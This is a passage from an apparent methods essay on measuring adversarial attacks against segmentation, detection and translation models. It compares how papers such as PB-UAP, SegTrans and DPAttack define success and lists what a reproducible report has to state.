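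Publishing the distribution of scores avoids having to choose a threshold. Halmosi and colleagues include histograms of the per-image mean IoU for the models they attacked. A reader can use a histogram to estimate the success rate at any threshold, though their scores are relative to the ground truth.

A threshold makes sense if it is based on how the output will be used. If a robot can still grasp an object when the predicted mask overlaps the true one by at least half, then the robot's owner wants to know the share of masks below that level.

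### What papers mean by success

Papers on segmentation have used "success rate" to mean several things. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), it is the share of pixels whose predicted class matches a map chosen by the attacker, rather than the ground truth or the clean prediction. A universal perturbation against the network FCN-8s achieved 79.5%, 92.1% and 97.2% at three perturbation sizes. This rate would be high even without an attack if the attacker's map resembled the real scene.

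Two papers by overlapping teams report the same kind of damage in different ways. *PB-UAP* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a universal perturbation, with a max-norm limit of 10/255, for attacking segmentation models. The abstract claims high attack success rates, but the paper defines no such rate and reports mean IoU on clean and attacked images. The table shows its results on Pascal VOC for three models, all built on the small classifier MobileNet, with the drops calculated from the published scores.

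| Model | Clean score | Post-attack score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 66.65 | 10.48 | 56.17 | 84.3% |
| DeepLabV1 | 53.50 | 9.73 | 43.77 | 81.8% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 70.62 | 12.19 | 58.43 | 82.7% |

The most vulnerable model is DeepLabV1 by post-attack score, DeepLabV3+ by absolute drop and PSPNet by relative drop. Including the three versions built on the larger ResNet50 doesn't change this. The relative drops are close together, so it is fair to conclude that the attack nearly destroys the performance of all three models.

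The same paper contains a result that measuring GFR could have explained. It compares PB-UAP with older attacks, including FFF, the forerunner of GD-UAP. FFF lowered the scores of the PSPNet and DeepLabV3+ models by 20 to 26 points, but the ResNet50 version of DeepLabV1 scored 58.90 both before and after the attack, and the MobileNet version lost only 0.01 points. Either the perturbation left the maps unchanged, or it changed them and the gains and losses cancelled out. Such exact cancellation would be surprising, since even random noise lowered the 2018 networks' scores by about half a point or more. A GFR of 0% would have shown that the maps were identical, and the researchers could then have checked whether the perturbation had reached the model.

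*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks computed on one segmentation model and used on another, with a limit of 8/255. It defines attack success rate as the clean mean IoU minus the post-attack mean IoU. This is the absolute drop, so its maximum is the clean score rather than 100%. A perturbation computed on a MobileNet version of FCN and used on the same network had a success rate of 52.38%. That removed almost all of the network's clean score of 52.98, though the rate could be misread as success on about half the images. A perturbation computed on another model had a higher success rate, 62.60%, against a version of DeepLabV3+ with a clean score of 75.62. However, it left that model with 13 points, about a sixth of its score.

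Post-attack scores and drops in score are also easy to confuse, because both are given in points of mean IoU. The caption of the main results table in *SegTrans* describes the entries first as success rates and then as the mean IoU under attack. If they were post-attack scores, the highest values would belong to the weakest attacks. Readers can tell which description is correct only by comparing the table with a later one, which repeats some of the values as success rates.

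The paper's stated goal for the attacker doesn't match its measure either. The formula for that goal maximises how often the perturbed output differs from the clean one, a strict count in which one changed pixel is enough. But the attack raises the cross-entropy relative to the ground truth, and the evaluation also uses the ground truth.

### A threshold in practice

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary success rate, the share of images on which the attack succeeds. The attack, DPAttack, uses only a model's final output. It finds a perturbation that works and keeps shrinking it while it still works, so it needs a yes-or-no test of success. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the predicted label is wrong. For segmentation, it succeeds if the IoU of the predicted mask falls below 0.5. For object detection,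 it succeeds if the average precision on the image, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted boxes match the objects, falls below 0.2.

The appendix that sets these conditions doesn't specify what the mask is compared with, which can determine whether an attack counts as a success. Suppose annotators mark an object of 100 pixels, the clean mask covers 55 of them and nothing else, and the perturbed mask covers 49 of those 55. Against the ground truth, IoU falls from 0.55 to 0.49, so the attack succeeds. Against the clean mask, IoU is 49/55, or 0.89, so the attack fails. If the clean mask had covered only 45 pixels, it would have met the ground-truth version of the condition without any attack. The two versions give nearly the same results if the clean masks are close to perfect.

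With the clean mask as the reference, the success rate is the share of images on which GFR(IoU) exceeds 50%. The average GFR could be modest even when the success rate is high, because a search for the smallest successful perturbation isn't designed to push the damage far beyond the threshold.

The rate also depends on how many times the attacker may query the model. The table compares ADBA, the strongest earlier attack tested, with the version of DPAttack that did best on these tasks.

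| Task and query limit | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, 50 queries | 4.5% | 36.0% |
| Segmentation, 1,000 queries | 43.5% | 68.0% |
| Detection, 50 queries | 17.0% | 43.5% |
| Detection, 1,000 queries | 39.5% | 70.5% |

On segmentation, DPAttack succeeds eight times as often as ADBA with 50 queries, but only about 1.6 times as often with 1,000. These comparisons are sound because both attacks must meet the same condition. DPAttack's success rates are higher on detection than on segmentation, but that comparison depends on the condition chosen for each task. A looser condition for segmentation, such as an IoU below 0.6, or a stricter one for detection, such as an average precision below 0.1, would be as defensible as the paper's and could reverse the order.

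### Translation

Relative drop is also used outside vision. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, measure attacks on machine translation by the relative decrease in the translation's score against a human reference.

A reference is harder to choose for text because a sentence has many correct translations. For example, the reference might be "the meeting was put off", the model's clean output "the meeting was postponed", and its output under attack "the meeting was put off". If the score for two sentences is twice the number of shared words divided by their total number of words, the clean output scores 0.67 and the output under attack scores 1, so the relative drop is −50%. GFR is 33% because the output changed. Neither value is very useful to a reader who would have accepted either sentence.

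The perturbation may also change the correct answer, as in optical flow. If an attacker replaces "Monday" with "Sunday" in the source text, a perfect translator changes the day as well, and both relative drop and GFR count this as damage.

### Use of GFR since 2018

Few papers use GFR by name. After the original paper, Ganeshan and colleagues plotted it in 2019 for their feature disruptive attack, and Chaubey and colleagues used it in May 2020 to restate the 2018 results on segmentation and depth. The three attack papers from 2024 to 2026 measure success in other ways, including *PB-UAP*, which studies universal perturbations against segmentation models, one of the cases GFR was made for.

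Three papers are too few to show that the measure has fallen out of use. A search for its name on the preprint server arXiv finds only the original paper and the 2020 survey. The search misses the 2019 paper, which uses GFR in its results, so it could also miss later papers. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has reported GFR by name since 2020.

One plausible reason these researchers choose other measures is that they work with annotated validation sets. They can compute a post-attack score with no extra work and compare it directly with the clean scores that other papers publish.

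### What a report has to state

Many of the disagreements above come from details that a paper can state in a sentence or two. To make a GFR reproducible, researchers have to report at least the following:

- The reference. Random noise gives FCN-Alex a GFR of 14.3%. The same formula with the ground truth as the reference would give 54.3%, because it would include all the errors the network makes anyway.
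- The metric, including which pixels and classes count. Croce and colleagues note that researchers commonly leave out background pixels when they train or test segmentation models. They keep the background as a class of its own, on the grounds that a model should be robust on every pixel.
- The range, and the cap if the metric has no upper limit of its own.
- The pooling. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* states that it adds up the pixel counts over all test images before it computes mean IoU. Averaging per-image scores can give a very different result.
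- The perturbation limit, with its norm and, for attacks that query the model, the number of queries. At 10/255, PB-UAP left the three MobileNet models with an average of 10.8 points on Pascal VOC and 5.3 on Cityscapes. At 8/255, the average that the paper reports for MobileNet models is above 16 points.
- The random-noise baseline, measured with the same metric and the same limit. *SegTrans* reports that Gaussian noise has a "success rate" of 2.53%, so its readers can see that a result of 2.76%, which the attack gave when a plain black image guided it, is practically a failure. For GFR the baseline can be several times higher, and it has to come from the model under test because it varies between networks.
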